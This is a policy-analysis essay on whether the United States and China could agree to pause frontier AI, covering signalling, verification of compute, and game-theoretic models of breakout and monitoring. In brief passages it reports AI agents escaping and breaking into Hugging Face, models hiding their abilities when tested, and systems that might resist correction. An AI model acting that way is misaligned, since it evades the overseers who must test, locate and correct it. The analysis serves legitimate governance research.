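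*Limits on a country's own laboratories* come closest to this. A government that planned to race would lose time at the frontier, while one that planned to pause would give up only work it was willing to stop. The sincere government still takes a risk, since its rival may keep going. But in Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, because most of its early progress comes from the leader's discoveries. If that example is realistic, an American government could impose limits for a few months without losing its lead.

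How convincing the limits would be depends on their details. A country intent on racing could easily accept a break as short as OpenAI's 11-day suspension, and limits on companies would show little if military projects were exempt. Limits would also be less convincing from a country that lacked the chips to race anyway, which is a problem for China. Its government might sincerely restrain its laboratories, but US officials might credit American export controls instead.

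*Published incident reports* set a racer back much less. A company that describes how its agents escaped may face embarrassment or lawsuits, but it can keep training models. The reports also show foreign governments how capable the models are, which might encourage them to race harder. The reports are better evidence of danger than of anyone's intentions. If both governments read the same account of the break-in at Hugging Face, and each knows that the other has read it, both may raise their estimates of the risk and expect the other to do the same. They would then need less trust in each other.

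A country in the AI race loses little by disclosing the locations of its data centres if its rival already knows them. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Disclosing a complete list would do the country more harm, because it would make secret work harder and show an enemy what to attack. Proving the list complete would also be difficult. Barnett points out that even an honest state would have to satisfy its rivals that it had no significant stock of hidden chips, including at sensitive military sites.

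Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, a state could switch off or disconnect its chips and let its rival's inspectors confirm it. Nobody could dismiss that as mere words. But even a sincere government would lose all the economic benefits of using those chips, so this is a crude way to tell sincere governments from insincere ones.

A government that intends to race loses very little by joining a public statement. Joint statements are still useful because each leader hears the other speak and knows that the other has heard him, which a private letter cannot achieve. If both governments were already willing to pause but unsure of each other, a joint statement could give them the common knowledge they lacked. It would help much less if one of them intended to race.

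Public statements can also push governments toward a race. When a president announces that "whoever wins AI, wins", officials in both capitals hear it, and each side knows that the other has heard it. A public expectation of a race could make racing an equilibrium again in the range where private doubt would otherwise lead to a pause.

A signal can change the outcome without being conclusive. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing would keep to a pause. Beijing then takes a step that a sincere government would always take and an insincere one would take a quarter of the time. Washington should now put the chance at 50%. That is enough for Washington to pause if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 50%, but not if it thinks the risk is 40%. A second, independent step like this would raise the chance to 80%, which is enough in both cases.

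### When knowing a rival's progress makes things worse

Some signals also reveal how advanced a country's AI is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies when such information is dangerous. Its model extends the one in *Racing to the precipice*, in which competitors can speed up by dropping precautions. In the extended model, two states are building a powerful military technology, and the one that performs better is likely, but not certain, to win.

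When both states' capabilities become public, the states compete less if they discover that they are far apart, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins. If they discover that they are close, each cuts its precautions to get ahead.

Public information makes disaster more likely than private information does only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead reliably brings victory. In one example with intense rivalry, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 would win about 65% of the time, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, two equally capable states that can see each other's capabilities take no precautions, and disaster is certain.

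Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the American government learned that its rival was closer than it had thought, and it hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

Secrecy had the opposite effect when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production. He hoped the United States would give up, but it built faster because it thought it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and the missile race was mostly about the number of missiles, not skipping precautions.

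Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states see a race as more decisive when they are confident about how to build the technology. By 1942, for example, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when they would have an atomic bomb. If more computing power reliably produces better AI, the race between the United States and China may be decisive too. The two countries are also only months apart, so detailed information about who is ahead could be dangerous.

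But the states in this model cannot stop racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can pause, finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can keep a new AI model secret until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Openness about capabilities may therefore help during a pause, even though it may be harmful during a race. Roussel and colleagues suspect that doubt about who is ahead would make a moratorium stable in more situations, but they have not modelled this.

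In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm would prefer to stop racing after confirming that its rival has stopped. Faster detection reduces the disadvantage of waiting. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and restore it only when detection becomes fast enough. Two governments with good satellites might likewise each keep racing while watching for the other to stop.

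### Do governments really reason like this?

Officials may not spend much time on what Beijing thinks Washington believes about Beijing's views. Governments are made up of people who disagree with each other, and laboratory experiments generally find that people reason only one or two steps ahead about what others will do.

This objection is strongest against the electronic mail game. A real official who had received several confirmations would probably stop worrying, and if each side expected the other's officials to do the same, the two sides could coordinate. Rubinstein's result is more useful as a warning about how much doubt private assurances can leave than as a prediction of what diplomats will do.

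The objection is weaker against the simpler results. Two governments that both put the risk at 50% will race if each wrongly thinks the other is unafraid, and that takes only one step of reasoning. There is little evidence that either government has a good idea of how much the other fears losing control. The 44% figure does not require a long chain of reasoning either. A government that had no idea what its rival would do, and so assumed it was equally likely to race or pause, would also switch from racing to pausing at 44%.

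Officials who think too little about the other side's beliefs can also cause a race. Jervis observed that leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful often fail to see why anyone would find them threatening. An American official may regard a new data centre in Texas as a precaution and a similar one in Inner Mongolia as a threat, without asking how the one in Texas looks from Beijing. Costly signals could help even this official. He can understand that a Chinese laboratory has stopped training its largest model without a theory of Chinese beliefs, as long as he has some way to see that it has stopped.

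## Can each side check that the other is holding back?

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the other complies. A government that could see its rival pause AI development would need much less confidence in what the rival says or fears. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more of the risks that cross their borders. But some requirements of a pause are much easier to check than others.

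### What there is to check

A rival might want to check where the AI chips are, what large training runs they are used for, what research is under way, and whether people can oversee the resulting systems. These get harder to check in roughly that order. Chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, but from outside the building it looks much like any other work the chips might do. Research may leave hardly any trace, since a few people can develop a better algorithm and describe it in a few pages.

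The hardest thing to check is whether people can oversee a system, because there is nothing to count. An inspector would have to predict how the system will behave in situations nobody has tested, including ones where it has a chance to resist correction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that a foreign tester must be sure of getting the right model and must test it without exposing either side's secrets. Technology can help with both. But the test also has to measure the right thing, and the paper warns that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage. China's 2026 safety framework mentions reports of models that hide their abilities when they notice a test. Even full access may not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, but only after it had happened.

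Counting compute can show restraint, but not that a system is controllable. A meter might prove that a data centre has not done enough computing to train a new frontier model, but it would not show whether last year's model obeys its operators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that, even if inspectors can prove a developer stayed under a technical limit, someone still has to show that staying under it deals with the danger.

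A pause is appealing partly because two governments can agree to stop without agreeing on which systems are safe, though they would need some agreement about safety before starting again.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assess how well states could verify several kinds of agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

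### Following chips from the factory

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement could require each new chip to be recorded at the factory and tracked through testing and packaging to a registered data centre.

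*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and judges that tracking new chips is technically feasible now. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production at a handful of factories. But the paper does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This gap matters more as China makes more of its own chips, because a chip registry would then depend more on access to Chinese factories. TechRadar quotes Bessent, the Treasury secretary, as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they try to develop their own, although he thinks they are many years behind.

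Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of a secret cluster.

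Aarne and Petrie propose a census of chips based on chip makers' records, followed by random visits to confirm that each registered owner still has its chips. They think this would cover most chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own them. They concede that a government could make companies falsify their records, and that nobody could conclusively prove that no secret government data centre exists.

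Chips could also report their location. Servers at known places send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The method needs new chips, or an extra processor beside old ones, and it depends on a secret key inside the device. Someone who extracted the key could use it to make another device reply as if it were the chip.

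### Looking for hidden data centres

Each country can use satellites to search for undeclared data centres without the other's permission. The most useful clue is cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity. Its building might cover only 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

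The clue disappears at smaller sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions and an illustrative calculation of how long each site would take to perform 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). The calculation assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

| H100 chips | Electricity | Cooling equipment | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
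|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 290 days |

Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and the loosest bans those above 10²⁷. A secret site with 1,000 chips could exceed the strictest limit in a month, and satellite monitoring would probably not detect the site. Exceeding the loosest limit would take about eight years with 10,000 chips, or more than nine months with 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they do not rule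 out that it could be done.

The figure of 10,000 chips comes from one study that used software to classify buildings in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the figure is for sites that nobody has tried to disguise.

Electricity records can also help investigators find data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories do too, so investigators could mistake them for data centres. There may be between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, which is few enough to examine one by one, although this is probably an undercount and misses Chinese sites in particular. A 0.1-megawatt data centre would be harder to pick out, because millions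 of medium-sized commercial customers each use about as much power. Investigators would also need the electricity companies' records, which a government hiding a data centre could refuse to hand over.

### Inspectors inside the building

Inspection needs almost no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start at once if governments let them in. They would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that no chips leave. They could also follow up suspicious satellite images if they had the right to visit other sites at short notice.

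Counting chips does not show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because they look the same either way. Scher and Thiergart's most practical proposal is to restrict the cables between chips. Chips in a large training run must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip answering questions needs to receive and send only a little text. A data centre could be split into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. It could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would check the wiring without needing to see any code.

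This would suit a pause on all large training runs, but not an agreement that allowed some of them, because inspectors would then have to tell the permitted runs from the banned ones.

### Checking what the chips have done

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips to catch forbidden training runs, and much later work builds on his proposal. In Scher and Thiergart's version, a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and the other side repeats parts of them to check whether the results match. Once it has confirmed enough jobs, the other side can work out whether the chips had time left over for anything forbidden.

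A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the other side can confirm how 7 million of them were used, the unexplained 200,000 are enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations at the rate used in the table. That is less than a third of the strictest proposed limit, but if the same gap appeared every month, the data centre could pass the limit in four months.

The jobs contain the developer's most valuable secrets, so Harack and colleagues propose that the two countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre to do the checking. While a job runs, the developer's equipment computes a short string of characters from the job's code and data. The string does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the developer later substituted different code or data. The developer then sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre, which confirms that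 the data matches the string, runs the agreed tests and reports only the result.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these strings. Otherwise, devices on the network cables could produce them. Baker and colleagues also suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate the chips' total computing. A developer that left a large job out of its register would then have to explain why its chips had used more electricity than the listed jobs needed.

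A determined government would look for ways around all this. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, such as how to detect code written specially to pass a partial repeat. They believe governments could probably get around these checks until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues sound more optimistic, saying that devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. Both could be right, because it is much easier to make a device that works than one that a hostile intelligence agency cannot fool. In August 2026 Barnett was still calling for monitoring technology to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

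### Guarantees built into the hardware

Aarne and Petrie propose putting a second, secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The secure processor could certify that the chip had followed certain rules without disclosing what else the chip had done, and could enforce those rules by refusing to run forbidden jobs. In a more drastic version, an agreed authority could switch the chip off remotely.

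Neither government would readily trust a secure processor that the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. If that required too much cooperation, each device could contain two processors, one from each side, and lock itself whenever their outputs differed. Each country could also build the protective cases for the other's chips.

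Even if both sides trusted the design, a factory might secretly alter some of the devices. Harack and colleagues note that examining the entire structure of an advanced chip would destroy it, so inspectors can do this only to a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in 1,000, which gives each altered device a 99.9% chance of escaping testing. If the factory altered 1,000 devices, the chance that all of them would escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so inspectors would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one.

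The chance of detection depends heavily on how many altered devices a cheat needs. It is under 10% with 100 devices and 95% with 3,000. Testing one device in 100 would almost always detect a batch of 1,000 altered devices. All these figures assume that the examiners recognise an altered device when they see one and that the factory cannot influence which devices they pick. Whether a 63% chance of detection is good enough depends on what a cheat would gain and what would happen if they were caught.

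Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret training run, which takes thousands of chips, but it is nearly useless against the theft of a model. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, and testing one device in 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of these devices in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues expected that features built into new chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. These features might also require active help from Nvidia and its Chinese competitor, Huawei.

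### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

A secret AI project needs people as well as chips, and some of those people may reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work as three separate ways to detect cheating, and they consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Reporting a violation by one's own government is also much riskier than reporting a company.

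Even if the agreement did not mention intelligence agencies, they would search for violations. Aarne and Petrie expect them to watch for leading AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, companies that look like fronts, and factories that someone could secretly turn into data centres. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would have trouble recruiting the best of them without anyone noticing. Watching researchers would reveal less if AI systems took over more of the research.

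Intelligence findings are hard to use in public because a government that explains how it knows something may lose the source. An outside body often cannot check the findings. Harack and colleagues would not rest an agreement on human sources alone, but they value such sources as a second check that states could set up comparatively quickly.

### What weakens checks on computing power

Most of these methods assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of compute in one place. Better algorithms weaken that assumption. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A job that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in about two years at the slow end of that range, or in less than seven months at the fast end. The data centre needed for dangerous AI might therefore be large enough for satellites to find when the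 two countries sign an agreement, but too small to find soon afterwards.

Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms help large developers too. The developers with the most compute are likely to stay ahead and could use their stronger systems to defend against weaker ones, so it may be enough to govern the most advanced systems at any given time. This is a reasonable answer for an agreement that lets development continue under supervision. It works less well for a pause, because developers that comply stop advancing while one that cheats catches up by improving its algorithms.

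The alternative is to restrict research on algorithms, and Barnett thinks some restriction would be necessary for governments to hold AI back for more than a few months. Verifying it would mean tracking researchers, interviewing them regularly about their work, and asking for access to classified programmes, which a state might refuse even if it had nothing to hide.

Developers can also spread a large training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with around 5,000 chips each, which are too small to attract attention. AI companies continue to publish better ways to train across sites. Governments could require smaller sites to accept monitoring, but they would then have many more sites to monitor. They could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious flows of data. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train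 a leading model across large numbers of home computers. If they are right, governments would not have to monitor home computers as well.

Harack and colleagues judged verification possible within a few years, even though they deliberately assumed that spreading computing across more sites would cost developers almost nothing and that algorithms would improve fast. Under those assumptions, verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones, so it depends more on equipment inside the buildings than on satellites.

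Undeclared chips make both problems worse. Some are smuggled and leave no proper records. Others may sit in military data centres that no government wants a rival to enter, and a state that expected a pause might stockpile chips in advance. Harack and colleagues say the best gaming graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Aarne and Petrie would mostly exempt these cards, because a government that bought enough of them to matter would probably attract attention.

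Finally, developers can make a model more capable after its main training run by training it further on particular skills or letting it work for longer on each problem. A limit on the main run would miss both. Some proposals therefore limit later training separately, but that limit is harder to enforce because later training takes less compute. Letting a model work for longer may need a large cluster, in which case existing monitoring might detect it.

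Compute would keep growing during a pause unless the agreement stopped that too. Gan points out that a country cheating later in the pause would therefore reach the frontier faster, leaving its rival less time to respond.

### How the means of restraint could disappear

Barnett's *The Closing Window* combines these trends to argue that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. He has in mind a ban on training runs above a certain size, with large groups of chips gathered in monitored data centres and limits on research that would undermine the ban. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Scher and Thiergart's survey.

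Some of the losses could be reversed, since a government that refuses inspectors now may admit them later. Chips that have spread around the world would be difficult to collect. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to undo, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

He puts the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model in the same category. He means a model that could do enormous harm itself, could substantially help build one that would, or could be modified to do either. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. The leading open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training, on many different chips. Even a government that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it. In July 2026 OpenAI had trouble finding everything still running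 on one family of its own models, even though it didn't have to prove anything to a rival.

Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, down to clusters of a few chips. Barnett therefore thinks a regime of restraint has to begin before anyone trains one. He also admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is. There is no agreement on how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers do not know what a model can do until they have trained it.

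He recommends five preparations, which he says would impose relatively small costs today:

- Governments should find out where existing chips are, act against smuggling and require new chips to report their location. They should also encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- They should keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on the machines that make chips.
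- They should pay for or require technology that can tell training from other uses and withstand attack by a state.
- They should make AI companies report their models' abilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips, and should protect employees who speak out.
- The United States and China should begin to exchange information, such as the locations of large data centres and what their most advanced models can do.

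A government that does not favour a pause could still see some value in these preparations, because most would also help it enforce ordinary safety rules at home. But the drawbacks may be larger than Barnett suggests, because the second preparation conflicts with the fifth. China already objects to export controls, so a policy designed to keep its factories behind could make an agreement less likely now, even if it made verification easier in ten years.

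### The price of letting a rival look

Arms control is rare, even though arms races are expensive and inspections can show whether the other side is cheating. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained this in 2020 as a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack or outdo. If the inspector needs to see more than the state can safely show, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with a perfect one.

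An inspector in an AI data centre might learn how the building is defended, how its chips are connected, or which intelligence agencies use it. A dishonest inspector might copy a model. These risks would differ for the two countries. American companies have stronger models, so they have more to lose from theft, and US agencies already accuse Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models. China has fewer data centres and might worry more about revealing their locations to a country that could destroy them.

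Gan's estimates of the cost of monitoring count only the resources it would use, not this loss of security, so they may make an agreement look easier to sustain than it would be.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced Harack and colleagues' survey, says an ideal check proves compliance while keeping each side's most important secrets safe. The neutral data centre and the secure processors are attempts at this. Simpler measures would also help. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centres next to advanced military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without getting access to the equipment.

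### Could an inspector recognise a superintelligence project?

In a 2023 paper, Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, studied how the trade-off works for dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian uses. According to Katzke and Futerman's account of the paper, two features matter. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, because inspectors must look more closely when the two look alike. The second is how far the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, because close inspection of a widely integrated technology will reveal a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Arms control has the best chance when the military uses are easy to distinguish and the technology is not widely integrated.

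AI in general fails on both counts. A model that summarises contracts can also summarise intercepted messages, and companies and armies already use AI for many kinds of work. Katzke and Futerman accept this and expect general arms control for AI to fail. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and so should stand out from civilian AI. They think fairly minor steps, such as keeping the computers that train it separate from those that run military AI, would protect most secrets. They add in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less compute, which are the trends that worry Barnett.

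Better monitoring would also not distinguish frontier research from companies' commercial work. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a leading laboratory at full speed uses 50% of its compute to develop stronger models, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers, all on the same kinds of chips. These shares are assumptions, but the mixture is realistic. The largest data centres in both countries will have ordinary customers, so a very large data centre is weak evidence that its owner is trying to build superintelligence.

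A complete halt to large training runs would avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors would not have to guess what each run was for. But in most of the models, the pause lets safety research continue, and some of that research consists of training AI systems to see how they go wrong. Inspectors would have to decide whether a run was meant to make a system safer or more capable, and it might do both.

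## How good must the checking be, and what would deter cheating?

No inspection system would catch every violation, so two governments considering a pause need to know how reliable inspection must be. Gan calculates this for a breakout, a secret advance by one party during an agreed pause. He uses the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier: 2.5 each for a joint pause, 1.0 each for a joint race, 3.2 for racing alone and 0.6 for pausing alone.

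### A pause that both sides pay to monitor

The game has five steps:

1. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If one advances, the monitoring may reveal it. Findings come at random, but more monitoring brings them sooner on average.
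5. If a finding comes within the response window, while the other country can still restore its position, that country chooses whether to restart its own development or keep waiting.

A country that discovers a breakout in time would restart, because restarting yields 1.0 and waiting yields only 0.6. Its rival knows this and can therefore expect 3.2 from breaking out if nobody notices in time and 1.0 otherwise. Complying yields 2.5, so breaking out stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%.

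Gan starts with a response window of 12 months, the time the trailing country would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. To have a 32% chance of detecting a breakout within that window, the monitoring must be good enough to detect one after 31 months on average. The average can be longer than the window because detections come at random times, and some come well before the average.

Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each of them and a joint race is worth 1.0. At the prices Gan assumes, monitoring that revealed a breakout after 18 months on average would cost the whole 1.5. An agreement is possible because the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs each country only 0.86, which leaves each with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

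Even then, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to race. If each expects the other to break out, each does better by breaking out too, even though both have paid for the monitoring.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

With a 32% chance of detection, a breakout would not be worth the risk, but a side that attempted one anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

This is good enough if the rival weighs its choices as the model assumes. But the rival might underestimate its chance of getting caught, or want control more than outsiders think. If control were worth 8 to it instead of 4, deterring it would take a 50% chance of detection under Gan's formulas. A government designing the monitoring therefore has to guess how ambitious its rival is.

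A government that wanted protection from a breakout, whatever its rival's motives, would need a stricter standard. If it would tolerate only a 10% chance that a breakout succeeded, the monitoring would have to reveal one after about five months on average. That would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. In this example, the most monitoring that both governments would accept is enough for them to deter each other, but it would still miss a breakout about half the time.

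Catching a breakout doesn't make anyone safe either. The country that complied responds by restarting AI development and racing, which in Gan's example doubles the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. It accepts that risk because racing wins back its share of control. The rest of the world benefits from the threat to race only while nobody has to carry it out.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

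In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so the later a country breaks out, the faster it catches up. The gap between the two countries' best systems stays the same throughout, so tracking it would not reveal this.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest monitoring that still deters (average months to a finding) | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
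|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The required chance of detection is 32% in every row, but the monitoring has less and less time to achieve it. After two years, deterrence takes about twice as much monitoring as at the start. Each country would then get only 0.70 from the pause, so it would rather race. Both would still agree to a pause as late as month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, deterrence is still technically possible, but neither government would accept the amount of monitoring it requires.

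An inspection system can therefore become too slow even if its performance doesn't change. If it takes ten months to discover a breakout, that is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later, because by then the trailing country needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

The date also moves a good deal when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would agree |
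|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The trailing country has as much compute as the leader | never |

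With monitoring at half the cost, the game no longer applies after month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Cooperation does not break down at that point.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, the trailing country normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement brings it up to the leader's rate, the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff from a joint pause to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries are willing to spend more on monitoring.

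The last row of the table matters most for China and the United States. In the main example, the trailing country catches up slowly because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. A country with as much compute as the leader could rely on its own research and would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind. That window is too short unless monitoring becomes cheaper. A pause may therefore get harder to agree on as China's chip supply improves.

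In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which the trailing country learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the time it needs to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. Gan does not model how the trailing country would react to either measure.

### How much the dates can bear

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the monitoring cost and the national payoffs for illustration. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it holds in every version he tries that has a window at all.

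The main example also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while its rival breaks out still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken would therefore be decisive only if the rival could use its temporary lead, perhaps in a military attack. Otherwise, the countries would have less to fear from a breakout than the dates suggest.

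Raising or lowering the risk of catastrophe from a race shortens the agreement. If the risk is 80%, as in the scenario behind the paper, the leader's threat to restart deters nobody at first, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

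Gan leaves out how much a country's security would suffer if the checks exposed its secrets to a rival. At the start of the pause, each country's payoff is only 0.64 higher than it would be in a race, so a government that put this harm above 0.64 would refuse to sign.

In the model, every finding is also true and visible to both sides. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and a government that learned of a breakout from a spy might be unable to prove it. On the other hand, the model treats each review of the agreement separately. If the countries expected to keep renewing it, each would have more to lose by cheating, which could make the pause last longer.

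### When checking only has to reassure

All of this assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would like to break out if it could get away with it. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers a joint pause to breaking out, so deterring a breakout requires no monitoring. The countries still need checks, because neither can be sure that the other shares this preference.

In the earlier version of the example where racing has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, whether one country races or both do, a government gets 2.2 from racing alone and 2.5 from a joint pause. Without checks, it should pause only if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will. Now suppose that each side has a 50% chance of discovering a breakout in time and would restart if it did. A government that pauses while its rival cheats would get 0.7 on average instead of 0.4, and one that cheats while its rival pauses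 would get 1.6 instead of 2.2. A government would then need to be only 25% sure that its rival will pause, rather than 67%.

This calculation extends Gan's formulas and ignores what the checks cost. It suggests that checks that fail half the time could still be very useful to two governments that both fear losing control of AI. They would be much less reassuring to a government that suspected its rival of wanting to dominate.

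### How large a head start would tempt a cheat?

Aarne and Petrie consider how likely a cheat must be to win for cheating to be worthwhile. On the scale described earlier, an agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning up to 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe nothing. When one side discovers that the other has cheated, both race, and there is at least a 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, the expected value of cheating is 1.5 × 0.9 × the cheat's chance of winning. This exceeds the agreement's value of 1 only if the chance of winning is above 74%. Quick detection would keep that chance closer to 50%, because the cheat would have only a small head start.

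If a breakout always wins when nobody discovers it in time, and has an even chance otherwise, the 74% limit requires a 52% chance of timely detection. This is well above Gan's 32%, mainly because a side caught cheating loses less in Aarne and Petrie's model. It ends up in an even race, where it can still expect about two-thirds of the agreement's value, compared with two-fifths in Gan's model.

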